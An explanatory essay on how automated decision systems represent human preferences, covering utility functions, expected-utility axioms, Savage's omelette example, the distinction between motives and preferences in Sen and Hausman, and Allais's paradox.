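# Using preferences as inputs to automated decisions, and why human motivation is hard to represent

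## Preferences, utility and what a decision system does with them

In decision theory, a preference is a person's judgment that one option is better than, worse than or as good as another. Automated systems that choose for people, or decide which options people see, need a record of these judgments. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) lists web recommender systems, configurators (programs that assemble a product from compatible parts), personal assistants and Mars rovers among the systems that use one. Route planners that weigh travel time against tolls need one too, as do rules that allocate school places from families' ranked lists. The stored representation that such a system computes with is called its preference model.

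The classic preference model is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. When an action could have several outcomes, the system compares actions by their expected utility, the average utility of each action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent is a utility maximiser if it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility under a single utility function. Treating a person as a utility maximiser is a large assumption, but a precise one, and it is almost entirely about how the person compares options.

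### From comparisons to a ranking

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the person finds A at least as good as B. They use it to define strict preference and indifference.

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: she finds A at least as good as B, and does not find B at least as good as A.
- Indifference, A ~ B: she finds each at least as good as the other.

A and B need careful definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which one someone prefers depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so a stored preference for "wood over bricks" may be wrong once her project changes. It is safer to compare the options' outcomes. The options should also be mutually exclusive. "I'd rather have a dog than a cat" is ambiguous if she could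 have both, and it means something different if she already has the cat.

Pairwise comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or judges them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The formal version uses weak preference: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

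Completeness is a stronger demand for some sets of options than for others. If every option is an investment portfolio, it seems reasonable to expect a person to compare any two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this with comparing two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, where it is doubtful that she should have an answer. Having no answer is different from being indifferent, so Pigozzi and colleagues treat incomparability and indifference separately. A user who ticks "no preference" on a form could mean either. A rough test is to add a small bonus to one of the options. This should make an indifferent user prefer that option, but it may well change nothing for a user who could not compare the two.

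A system often does not need the whole ranking. Someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to the rest does not need to rank the other four. A utility function requires both conditions, but people sometimes violate them, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to satisfy them.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function can represent only complete and transitive preferences, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, her utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. A person who cannot compare two options has no utility function either, because any two numbers would either rank the options or make them equal.

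The converse is easy to show, at least for a finite list of options. If the preferences are complete and transitive, we can set each option's utility to the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. A better option then always gets a higher number, and equally good options get the same number. So for a finite list, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

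Numbers of this kind are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, the numbers 300, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. Ordinal numbers are enough for a system that picks the best of several outcomes that are certain, but they can't be meaningfully averaged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's decision theory entry, one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the order of all four outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

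To get numbers whose intervals are meaningful, we need to know more about the person, and the standard way is to ask about lotteries. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took it up in the 1940s. Suppose the traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, its utility is 0.75. If she were indifferent at a chance of 1/10, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, hardly higher than Amsterdam's.

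The numbers at the end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Their zeros and degree sizes are different, but comparisons between intervals give the same result on both. Decision theorists call a utility scale like this an interval scale, or a cardinal utility function.

All this takes for granted that the traveller evaluates lotteries by their expected utility, and it is fair to ask why she should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by going back to her preferences; they added the full axiomatic derivation to the second edition of their book on games, as an appendix. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. In its modern statement it has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity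 are two of them. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This sounds wrong to many people when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, though most of them would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. In other words, whatever two lotteries have in common should make no difference to how she ranks them. (There are well-known choices in which many people go against independence.)

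The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes makes her rank every lottery by its expected utility,

EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome O beside it. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Any other function u′ that does the job has the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

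This uniqueness clause limits what a programmer may do with the numbers. Ratios between utilities are meaningless because they change with the scale. Cardiff's utility is a third more than Bangkok's on the scale from 0 to 1, but a quarter more on the scale from 1 to 5. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers could have the same preferences between every pair of options, including lotteries, even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. An allocation rule that adds up their utilities therefore needs a further assumption, which their preferences don't provide, to put them on a common scale.

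The utilities in the theorem represent preferences a person already has, so they don't explain why she has them. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) attributes the opposite reading to students who meet expected utility for the first time. They take the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing, calculate the utility of a coin-flip for $100, and suppose that they have explained why the person wants the bet.

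Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that determined preferences, until Vilfredo Pareto objected early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of expected utility was new because it rested on preferences. A 9 in a system's table is therefore shorthand for a pattern of comparisons, not a measurement of enjoyment, and if the person sincerely rejects one of those comparisons, the number has to change. The shorthand is useful because, as long as the axioms hold, a few answers settle a vast number of comparisons that the person was never asked to make.

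### The sixth egg

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with known odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such decisions in a book that, according to Jeffrey (1977) in *Savage's Omelet*, made Bayesian decision theory respectable. (Bayesian here means that the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief.) Savage distinguished acts, which the person can choose, from states of the world, which she cannot control and may be unsure about, and from outcomes, which are what she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. The utilities are again unique up to scale and zero point.

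His example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to do something with a sixth, which may be bad. She can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. Suppose her utilities are these:

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | Ruined omelette: 0 |
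| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 6 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 6 | Five-egg omelette: 7 |

The 10 and the 0 are the free end points. The other numbers have a definite meaning. A utility of 6 for the five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash means that she is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 60% chance of the perfect omelette and a 40% chance of ruin. The expected utilities then depend on how likely she thinks it is that the egg is bad:

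| Act | 10% chance of a bad egg | 20% chance of a bad egg |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 |
| Throw away | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2 |

The best act changes from breaking the egg into the bowl to breaking it into the saucer when her estimate of the chance that it is bad rises from 10% to 20%. Her utilities are the same in both columns, so the change comes only from her belief about the egg. The two acts tie at one chance in seven. Throwing the egg away is not the best act in either column, and would be only if she thought the egg more than 75% likely to be bad.

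The example also shows how treating ordinal numbers as cardinal can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a programmer asks the cook only to rank the six outcomes, and numbers them by the counting method. The perfect omelette gets 6, the one with a saucer to wash gets 5, the plain five-egg omelette gets 4, the two outcomes that tie get 3 each, and ruin gets 1. These numbers match her ranking exactly. But at a 20% chance of a bad egg, the averages are 5.0 for the bowl and 4.6 for the saucer, so the program breaks the egg into the bowl because the counts put ruin much too close to the other outcomes.

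### What a system needs

In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2016), the logician Richmond Thomason uses an omelette example to illustrate a decision that comes down to calculating expected utility. There are few outcomes, the preferences over them are plain, and the probabilities are easy enough to estimate. He also gives examples that are much less straightforward. A diner with a moderately sized menu and wine list has more than 400,000 possible combinations to choose from, and may not have a complete ranking of them. Someone planning a trip to the airport has to work out possible sequences of actions before ranking them. A factory scheduler has to meet order dates, keep work in process short, make full use of the machines and avoid disruption on the shop floor. Sales staff will care most about the dates and production managers about the machines, and Thomason doubts that any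 single coherent utility function would reconcile these priorities.

For a system that is to choose in line with someone's preferences, Thomason names three requirements:

1. a framework in which to represent the preferences;
2. a method of elicitation, that is, of finding out preferences by putting questions to the person, which yields enough of them to guide the choices the system will face;
3. a way of incorporating the preferences into the algorithm that was going to do the task anyway.

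For the omelette, the representation, elicitation and algorithm are all trivial. The representation is a table of six numbers. Elicitation takes only four lottery questions, since two of the numbers can be set arbitrarily. The algorithm multiplies, adds and picks the largest total. For the restaurant menu, the same approach fails at elicitation, because nobody will answer 400,000 questions. A workable representation has to use some structure in the diner's tastes, such as the fact that her choice of wine depends on the main course but not on the dessert. For the airport trip, the algorithm is the difficult part. Preferences should guide the search for a plan, because a system that waits to compare finished plans may never reach the comparison. The three requirements also constrain one another. A compact representation is of little use if people cannot answer the questions needed to fill it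 in, and careful answers are wasted if the algorithm can use only one number per option.

The builder of a decision system first has to decide what the input represents, because a motive, which is whatever moves a person to act or to prefer as she does, is not yet a preference. The builder must also judge whether the person is close enough to a utility maximiser for a utility function to describe her preferences. The builder then chooses a form for storing the preferences and fills it by asking people what they prefer, checking whether their answers express anything settled, and inferring preferences from what they do. Some of what matters to people, such as their reasons, intentions and commitments, does not fit into a ranking and needs a separate representation. The system can act only after these steps, usually on a preference model that still has gaps and may go out of date while in use.

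## Motives and preferences: deciding what the input stands for

A preference model records that one option ranks above another, but people use the word "preference" for at least four kinds of ranking. Before collecting any data, the builder has to decide which kind the model will hold. Take someone who prefers tea to coffee:

- As a disposition to choose, her preference means that she takes tea when both are on offer. Paul Samuelson and later economists built the theory of revealed preference on this idea, since an observer can record choices but not states of mind.
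- As liking, it means that she enjoys tea more.
- As a matter of personal welfare, it means that tea is better for her, whether or not she enjoys it more.
- As an all-things-considered ranking, it means that tea comes out ahead once she has weighed everything that matters to her, including other people's interests and her own obligations. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, urges economists to settle on this single conception.

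The four rankings will mostly agree about drinks, but they can easily differ for other choices. Suppose a woman has three ways to spend the hour after eleven at night: watching another episode of a series, sleeping, or talking on the phone with a friend whose marriage is breaking up. She always answers when the friend rings and would never consider refusing, although the calls upset her and leave her tired. On other nights she usually lets the next episode play, although she thinks she ought to be asleep and regrets it in the morning.

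| What the ranking ranks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Call | Episode | Sleep |
| What she enjoys | Episode | Sleep | Call |
| What is good for her | Sleep | Episode | Call |
| All things considered | Call | Sleep | Episode |

The rows describe different things, and confusing any two of them causes a different mistake. If a program treats her viewing log as her considered ranking, it will keep starting the next episode. If it treats her welfare as her considered ranking, it will silence her phone at eleven, and she will miss her friend's call. The opposite confusion is just as bad. A workplace wellbeing survey that treats her considered ranking as a measure of welfare will record the calls as good for her.

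Choices are also a weak definition of preference because they depend on what the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a man orders a gin and tonic, is given a glass of petrol, and mistakes it for his drink. If he picks up the glass, he has chosen petrol, but a model of his preferences shouldn't record that he prefers it. Choices also depend on what is available. Hausman therefore holds that a choice results from preferences, beliefs and constraints together, so it can't define any one of them.

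Hausman still ties choice closely to the considered ranking. According to *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen, 2013), his later book holds that people choose whatever they rank highest among the options they believe they have. On this view, the woman who watches another episode prefers, all things considered, to watch it. Hausman accepts that this leaves economists unable to discuss akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, and he thinks economics can manage without it. The designer of a bedtime app can't manage without it, and should keep the woman's choices and her considered ranking in separate columns.

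### Two people with the same ranking

What a person tells an adviser may not yet be a ranking of options. Researchers in qualitative decision theory, who look for ways to automate decisions without requiring exact numbers, give the example of Aethelred, who visits a financial planner. He is restless at work and would rather retire early, though nobody will force him out because of his age. He is also uneasy about his health, unsure about the markets and less willing to take financial risks than he used to be. He sums all this up by telling the planner that he wants to retire at 60.

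The planner describes some scenarios based on that goal, and Aethelred is unhappy with all of them. When the planner asks why he chose 60, he has no good answer because he picked the number arbitrarily. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger than his reasons for leaving. The planner mentions that a large proportion of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied too. By the end of the meeting, Aethelred has put the question off for at least five years and plans to make a real effort to like his job in the meantime.

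A program that had stored "60 above 65" after his first sentence would have planned his savings around an idea he gave up the same day. He had named a goal without saying what he would have to sacrifice for it. His preference also rested partly on the belief that retirement would cure his restlessness, which the planner's remark about other retirees made doubtful. The question "why?" made him weigh his restlessness, his worries and his attachment to his salary against one another. He already had all of these, so the planner didn't need to give him new values.

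Even a ranking that survives such questions is hard to use without the motives behind it. Suppose that two more clients, Ruth and Colin, both rank retiring at 60 above staying in their jobs until 65, and neither wavers. Ruth is in poor health and finds the working day exhausting. Colin is perfectly well and bored. In the planner's records they look identical. Now an old colleague offers each of them a new and interesting job until 65, with the same hours and pay as the present one. Colin ranks it above retirement, while Ruth still wants to stop at 60. Other offers separate them in other ways:

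| New option | Ruth (ill health) | Colin (boredom) |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting new job, same hours, until 65 | Worse than retiring at 60 | Better than retiring at 60 |
| Present job at a third of the hours, until 65 | Probably better | Probably worse |
| Present job until 65, after a treatment that restores full health | Better | Does not apply |

Completeness and transitivity don't determine where a new option belongs in a ranking. If retiring at 60 beats the present job, a new option could go above both, between them or below both without violating either condition. With three new options, sixty rankings without ties meet both conditions (5! = 120 orderings of five options, half of which have retirement above the present job). Which of these is Ruth's or Colin's depends on why they wanted to retire. Motives determine how a ranking extends to options that nobody asked about. They also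 determine when it is out of date, so the planner should check with Ruth again after her treatment, and with Colin after a change of manager.

A decision theorist can reply that Ruth and Colin never shared a preference, because the planner described the outcomes badly. Ruth was comparing rest with exhaustion, and Colin was comparing freedom with tedium. If the descriptions included everything that mattered to each client, their rankings would show the difference, and there would be no need to store motives separately. This is correct, and fuller descriptions are often the best way to use information about motives. But the planner has to know the clients' motives to write those descriptions. If a form has fields only for income and retirement date, the planner won't know to add tedium until somebody learns that it is why Colin is leaving.

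Knowing one motive doesn't always tell us what someone will choose, either. Someone who is both ill and bored might or might not take the interesting job, depending on how ill and how bored she is. Asking "why?" narrows the sixty rankings, sometimes to one and often to a handful.

### Sen's rational fool

Economists had a reason for leaving motives out. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth declared that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, though he thought most actual people were impure egoists. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asks why Edgeworth built so much on a principle he believed to be false. Part of the answer is that Edgeworth meant to apply it only to war and contract, where he thought moral feeling had little force. Another part is that later economists made the principle nearly impossible to refute by defining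 a person's utility as a numerical record of her choices. Under that definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

Sen objects that this leaves the theory explaining little, because it defines preferences only by the behaviour they are supposed to explain. He grants Samuelson that the theory has some content, since inconsistent choices would contradict it. But a choice may reflect a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one, and the theory cannot separate them. To separate them, Sen distinguishes three motives.

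Self-interest, in the narrow sense, is the pursuit of one's own welfare, where that welfare depends only on what one has oneself. Sympathy is when other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Sen's example is someone who is sickened by knowing that others are being tortured. Commitment is a motive for acting that does not depend on one's own welfare. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, give the case of someone who feels compelled to intervene even though she will be worse off. Promises, principles and loyalty to a group can all motivate people in this way. Cudd points out in *Commitment as Motivation* that a commitment need not be admirable, since people have made real sacrifices for bad causes.

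The difference between sympathy and commitment can change which plan suits a client. Suppose a third client, Martin, ranks retiring at 60 above working until 65 because his widowed father needs looking after. His motive might be sympathy, because his father's loneliness makes him miserable, or commitment, because he promised his sister, who has done all the caring so far, that he would take over when he turned 60. Now suppose a carer becomes available and his father adores her. Martin can hire her and keep working if his motive was sympathy, but if it was the promise, he still has to retire unless his sister releases him.

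Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that checking whether an act made someone happier won't distinguish sympathy from commitment, so a program couldn't use that test to identify Martin's motive. A man who keeps a promise may well feel better for it, even if he kept it for another reason. Commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for acting, whatever the act's effect on his welfare. Peacock also notes that sympathy in Sen's basic sense is only a feeling, which may not lead to action. A record showing that Martin is sad about his father is therefore weak evidence that sadness is why he is retiring.

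In "Rational Fools," Sen criticizes economics for using one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to be done, and her actual behavior. He argues that a person who had no use for these distinctions could be perfectly consistent and still be something of a fool.

The obvious repair is to store more than one ordering. John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, had already given each person two: her subjective preferences, and the ethical preferences that she has when she takes an impartial view. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) recounts Sen's complaint that this leaves her without guidance when the two disagree. He proposes "rankings of preference rankings" as a way to express moral judgments. Writers on Sen often call these meta-rankings. Martin's case shows how one would work. He has three options, and he can rank them in at least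 three ways:

| Basis of the ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own comfort | Leave it to his sister | Hire a carer | Retire and care |
| His comfort and his feelings for his father | Hire a carer | Retire and care | Leave it to his sister |
| His promise | Retire and care | Hire a carer | Leave it to his sister |

Martin might judge it best to act on the bottom row, next best to act on the middle row, and worst to act on the top one. That judgment is his meta-ranking. If he then keeps postponing his retirement, a program that stores the meta-ranking can record that he is falling short of a standard he accepts. A program with a single ordering fitted to his behaviour could only lower its estimate of how much he cares about his promise.

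Three options allow six strict rankings and five allow 120, so a complete meta-ranking over five options would have to order 120 items. A designer would realistically store only the few rankings that match motives the person recognises in himself. A harder problem is that a meta-ranking does not record how strongly the person prefers one ranking to another. Martin may rank his promise above his comfort and still think it right to break the promise if keeping it would bankrupt him, but no ordering of the three rows shows how large a loss would justify breaking it.

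### One ranking or several

Peter and Schmid divide Sen's critique into three steps: commitments are important in human behaviour; rational choice theory, at least as most economists interpret it, cannot accommodate them; and so we need a different theory of rational action. Nobody in the symposium they introduce disputes the importance of commitments, so the disagreement starts at the second step.

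Cudd's version of Sen's analysis helps to locate it. She separates three assumptions that economists often run together:

1. self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption;
2. self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own expected welfare;
3. self-goal choice: she chooses so as to achieve her own goals, whatever they are.

Sympathy refutes the assumption of self-centred welfare, but economists can easily drop that assumption by including other people's welfare in the person's utility function. Commitment refutes the assumption of a self-welfare goal. Dropping this assumption is a bigger change, but the mathematics still works, because a utility function can represent the goal of keeping a promise as easily as the goal of being comfortable. The main dispute is over self-goal choice. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*,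 argues that a person can follow rules that take her beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. If he is right, no utility function built from her goals will account for everything she does.

Hausman responds by keeping a single ranking and requiring it to reflect everything that bears on the choice. He agrees with Sen that choices don't define preferences and that many different considerations influence them. But he sees a commitment as one of the causes of a preference rather than a rival to it. On this account, Martin's promise has already influenced his ranking when he puts retirement first. No consideration is left outside the ranking for him to act on, so he can't choose against his own preferences.

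Sen thinks that people can choose against their preferences. In his example, he is enjoying the view from an aeroplane but lowers his window shade so that the passenger next to him can play a silly computer game. He describes this as a choice against his preferences, made under a restriction he imposes on himself. Hausman replies that a self-imposed restriction isn't a real constraint, since Sen could leave the shade up. In Hausman's view, Sen accepts the rules of courtesy, and given those rules he most prefers to lower the shade. Lehtinen finds it implausible that Sen preferred the shade down, and adds that Hausman's argument persuades only those who already accept that preferences are total. Lehtinen seems right about the ordinary meaning of "prefer", since most people who give up the view would say that they preferred to keep it.

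Hausman has a better argument from game theory, where he thinks only total rankings allow predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get £3 each, and if both defect they get £1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets £4 and the other gets nothing. Each earns £1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two people who care only about their own money will both defect. Yet many real people cooperate. Hausman explains that they care about something besides the money, so the sums don't represent their preferences and they are really playing a different game. If preferences left out such concerns, a theorist who knew all the players' preferences and beliefs still couldn't predict their choices.

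Lehtinen agrees that the numbers in a game should reflect everything that motivates the players, but he sees a gap in the argument, because preferences and beliefs alone don't yield a prediction. The theorist also needs a solution concept, which is a rule for deriving the players' choices from their preferences and beliefs. A commitment might belong in that rule, or it might work as a constraint, as it seems to on the aeroplane. Lehtinen doubts that the tools of economics can settle where it belongs.

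A designer who follows Hausman stores one considered ranking for the program to act on and keeps a record of what produced it. The record is for extending and updating the ranking, and the program must not count its contents a second time. Suppose Martin takes his promise into account and gives 8 points to caring for his father himself and 9 to hiring the carer. If a programmer then adds 3 points to every option that keeps a promise, caring for his father himself scores 11 and wins, although Martin judged hiring the carer better. The opposite error occurs when the stored ranking covers only Martin's welfare but the programmer assumes it covers everything, so the promise is left out. To avoid both errors, the model needs a record of what the person considered when ranking the options.

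The philosopher Philip Pettit also thinks that rational choice theory has room for commitment, but he reaches this view by widening the notion of desire. Peter and Schmid report that he distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a phenomenal desire is one that the person feels, like a craving, while a non-phenomenal desire is being set on bringing something about, whether or not any feeling comes with it. Martin may feel no wish to leave his job and still be set on leaving it, which is enough for the theory to treat keeping the promise as one of his goals.

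This casts doubt on Sen's claim about self-goal choice. Pettit distinguishes commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them, and he objects strongly to the idea that people acting on a commitment don't act on their own goals. Cudd frames the worry as a dilemma. If the commitment moves Martin from outside, the action isn't really his, but if it moves him from within, keeping the promise has become one of his own goals.

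A designer who accepts Pettit's answer would keep a single store of goals, including those the person doesn't feel drawn to. The designer would also word questions differently, since asking "What would you like?" encourages people to report cravings, while "What are you going to make sure happens?" is more likely to get them to mention the promise.

Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, sides with Sen and answers the dilemma by denying that every goal belongs to an individual. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had argued in 2001 that the rationality of committed action depends on people intending and acting as members of a group. Someone who identifies with a group asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player choosing as an individual always gets £1 more by defecting. Players choosing as a group compare pairs of actions and find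 that they earn the most, £6 in total, if both cooperate. Each then does their part in the joint plan. Schmid argues that Sen's puzzling claim makes sense when applied to such shared goals, because a player who cooperates is pursuing a goal that belongs to the group and not to her alone.

Hausman could still say that a player who thinks in this way prefers to cooperate, all things considered, and record that in her ranking. The entry would correctly predict her next move, but it would omit whether the goal is shared, which a designer may need to know. A goal that two people share usually lapses when one of them abandons it, whereas a private goal need not end when someone else gives it up. If Martin and his sister have a joint plan for their father's care and she moves abroad without telling him, he may no longer have a reason to retire, even though his tastes haven't changed. Following Schmid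 and Anderson, the designer would store whose goal it is, who else belongs to the group and what would end the arrangement. A household assistant would record some goals as the household's rather than try to reconstruct them by adding up what each member likes.

Cudd's own solution is what she calls tacit commitments, which regulate a person's behaviour without ever becoming conscious or explicit. They are often social norms, like the courtesy that stops a guest from taking the last mango in the bowl. People rarely mention them when asked for their preferences, because they have never thought of them as preferences. A designer who takes the idea seriously will expect to discover some of these commitments only when the program violates them.

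None of these positions has become the accepted theory of what preferences are, and Lehtinen suspects that Hausman and Sen disagree less than they seem to. There is still a strong case for acting on a single considered ranking, since the program has to choose one action. But the case for storing only that ranking is weak, because the ranking fails as soon as circumstances change, such as when a new carer arrives or a sister moves abroad. Hausman himself asks economists to study what determines preferences.

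### Reasons, good reasons and desires

A designer who decides to record motives will probably ask people for their reasons, but "reason" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action and help to justify it, from motivating reasons, which the agent sees as favouring the action and acts on. The same fact can be both. If a government taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, its motivating reason may also justify the tax. If it taxes them because some of its members own shares in a company that makes low-sugar drinks, the tax may still be justified, but not by the reason that motivated it.

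Aethelred asked to retire at 60 because he was restless. Whether that was a good reason depended on whether retirement would relieve the restlessness. When a program asks someone "why?", it gets a motivating reason, which is the right kind for predicting how the person would rank new options. Deciding whether to help or to raise a doubt also requires considering the justifying reasons. A planner who ignores them will finance a client's mistakes, but one who considers nothing else will end up making the client's decisions. Aethelred's planner offered a fact about retirees and left the decision to him.

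What moves a person also differs from what explains her action. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him, and his belief in it explains the killing. She is faithful, so nothing justifies it. This distinction is useful in a database. Suppose Ruth wants to retire because her illness will get worse. A programmer could store the sentence "Ruth believes that her illness will get worse", which may remain true whatever the doctors find. Or he could store the claim itself, "the illness will get worse", as the reason for her ranking. If a new scan then shows that the illness has stopped progressing, the program can compare the result with the claim and ask her whether she still wants to retire.

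Justifying reasons can also be partial. A person may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning that each counts to some extent but can be outweighed. An all-things-considered preference is what a person arrives at after weighing them. When someone gives a single reason in answer to a question, a program should treat it as one consideration among others. Otherwise it may mistake that reason for the person's overall preference, as the example of Aethelred's first sentence shows.

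One way to simplify all this is to treat every motive as a desire of some strength. Some philosophers defend a related view about justification, that a person's reasons to act depend ultimately on her desires, plans and projects, or on those she would have if she reasoned properly from her current ones. This view easily explains how reasons can move people, but moral reasons are harder to explain this way because they seem to apply even to people who don't care about them.

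Whether every motive is a desire depends on what "desire" means. If it covers whatever a person is set on bringing about, then everyone who acts intentionally has a desire, and Martin has a desire to keep his promise. This usage is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it. If "desire" means a felt want, or a want for one's own benefit, the claim that everyone acts from desire is much more interesting and probably false. Its defenders can always suggest a hidden benefit. Perhaps Martin keeps his word because a reputation for honesty will help him later. Cudd answers that this conflicts with how acting on a promise often feels, and that once economists talk about states of mind at all, they have no theoretical reason to insist on reducing motives to such desires.

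Whatever philosophers decide, a program should treat promises and felt wants differently because they end in different ways. If Colin stops wanting an interesting job, the new offer loses its appeal, and the program can lower the offer's score. Martin's promise still stands if he stops wanting to keep it, because only his sister can cancel it. A program that adjusted all its weights to match his mood would gradually stop counting the promise during a bad month.

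## Deciding whether to model a person as a utility maximiser

A program that takes risks on a person's behalf needs cardinal utilities, and the usual way to get them is to assume the person is a utility maximiser. Machine learning relies heavily on this assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds it both in programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour and in the methods that train chatbots on human ratings.

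"People maximise expected utility" can mean any of three things:

- Descriptive claim: people really have degrees of belief and strengths of desire, which produce their choices in the way the formula describes.
- As-if claim: whatever goes on in people's heads, the formula predicts their choices well enough.
- Normative claim: people ought to choose as a maximiser would, and make a mistake when they don't.

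The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) treats the descriptive claim as a bolder version of the as-if claim. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the as-if claim in 1948 by comparing people to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he may not know any. A music app that predicts a listener's next song needs only the as-if claim, but a pension program that overrides a client's choice because it conflicts with her other choices needs the normative one.

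### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that challenge expected utility theory. A person chooses first between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D. For each choice, she draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
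| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both choices. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.89·u₁ + 0.01·u₀

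and subtracting 0.89·u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11·u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀.

Choosing D over C requires

0.10·u₅ + 0.90·u₀ > 0.11·u₁ + 0.89·u₀

and subtracting 0.89·u₀ from both sides leaves

0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀ > 0.11·u₁,

which is the opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much she cares about money.

The two choices violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same prize in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect how she ranks either pair. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

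The pattern is common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of the 29 subjects in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky showed it. Expertise doesn't remove it. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, found some of it among traders from the Chicago Board of Trade as well as among students.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these people are making a mistake. Savage chose A and D when he first saw the lotteries, then laid them out by ticket number, as in the table, and decided that choosing D had been an error. Defenders who reply this way keep expected utility as a standard for rational choice but give up the claim that it describes how people choose. Allais would have rejected the reply, because his example was an argument about what a rational person may do, and he thought a rational person may well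 care about certainty.

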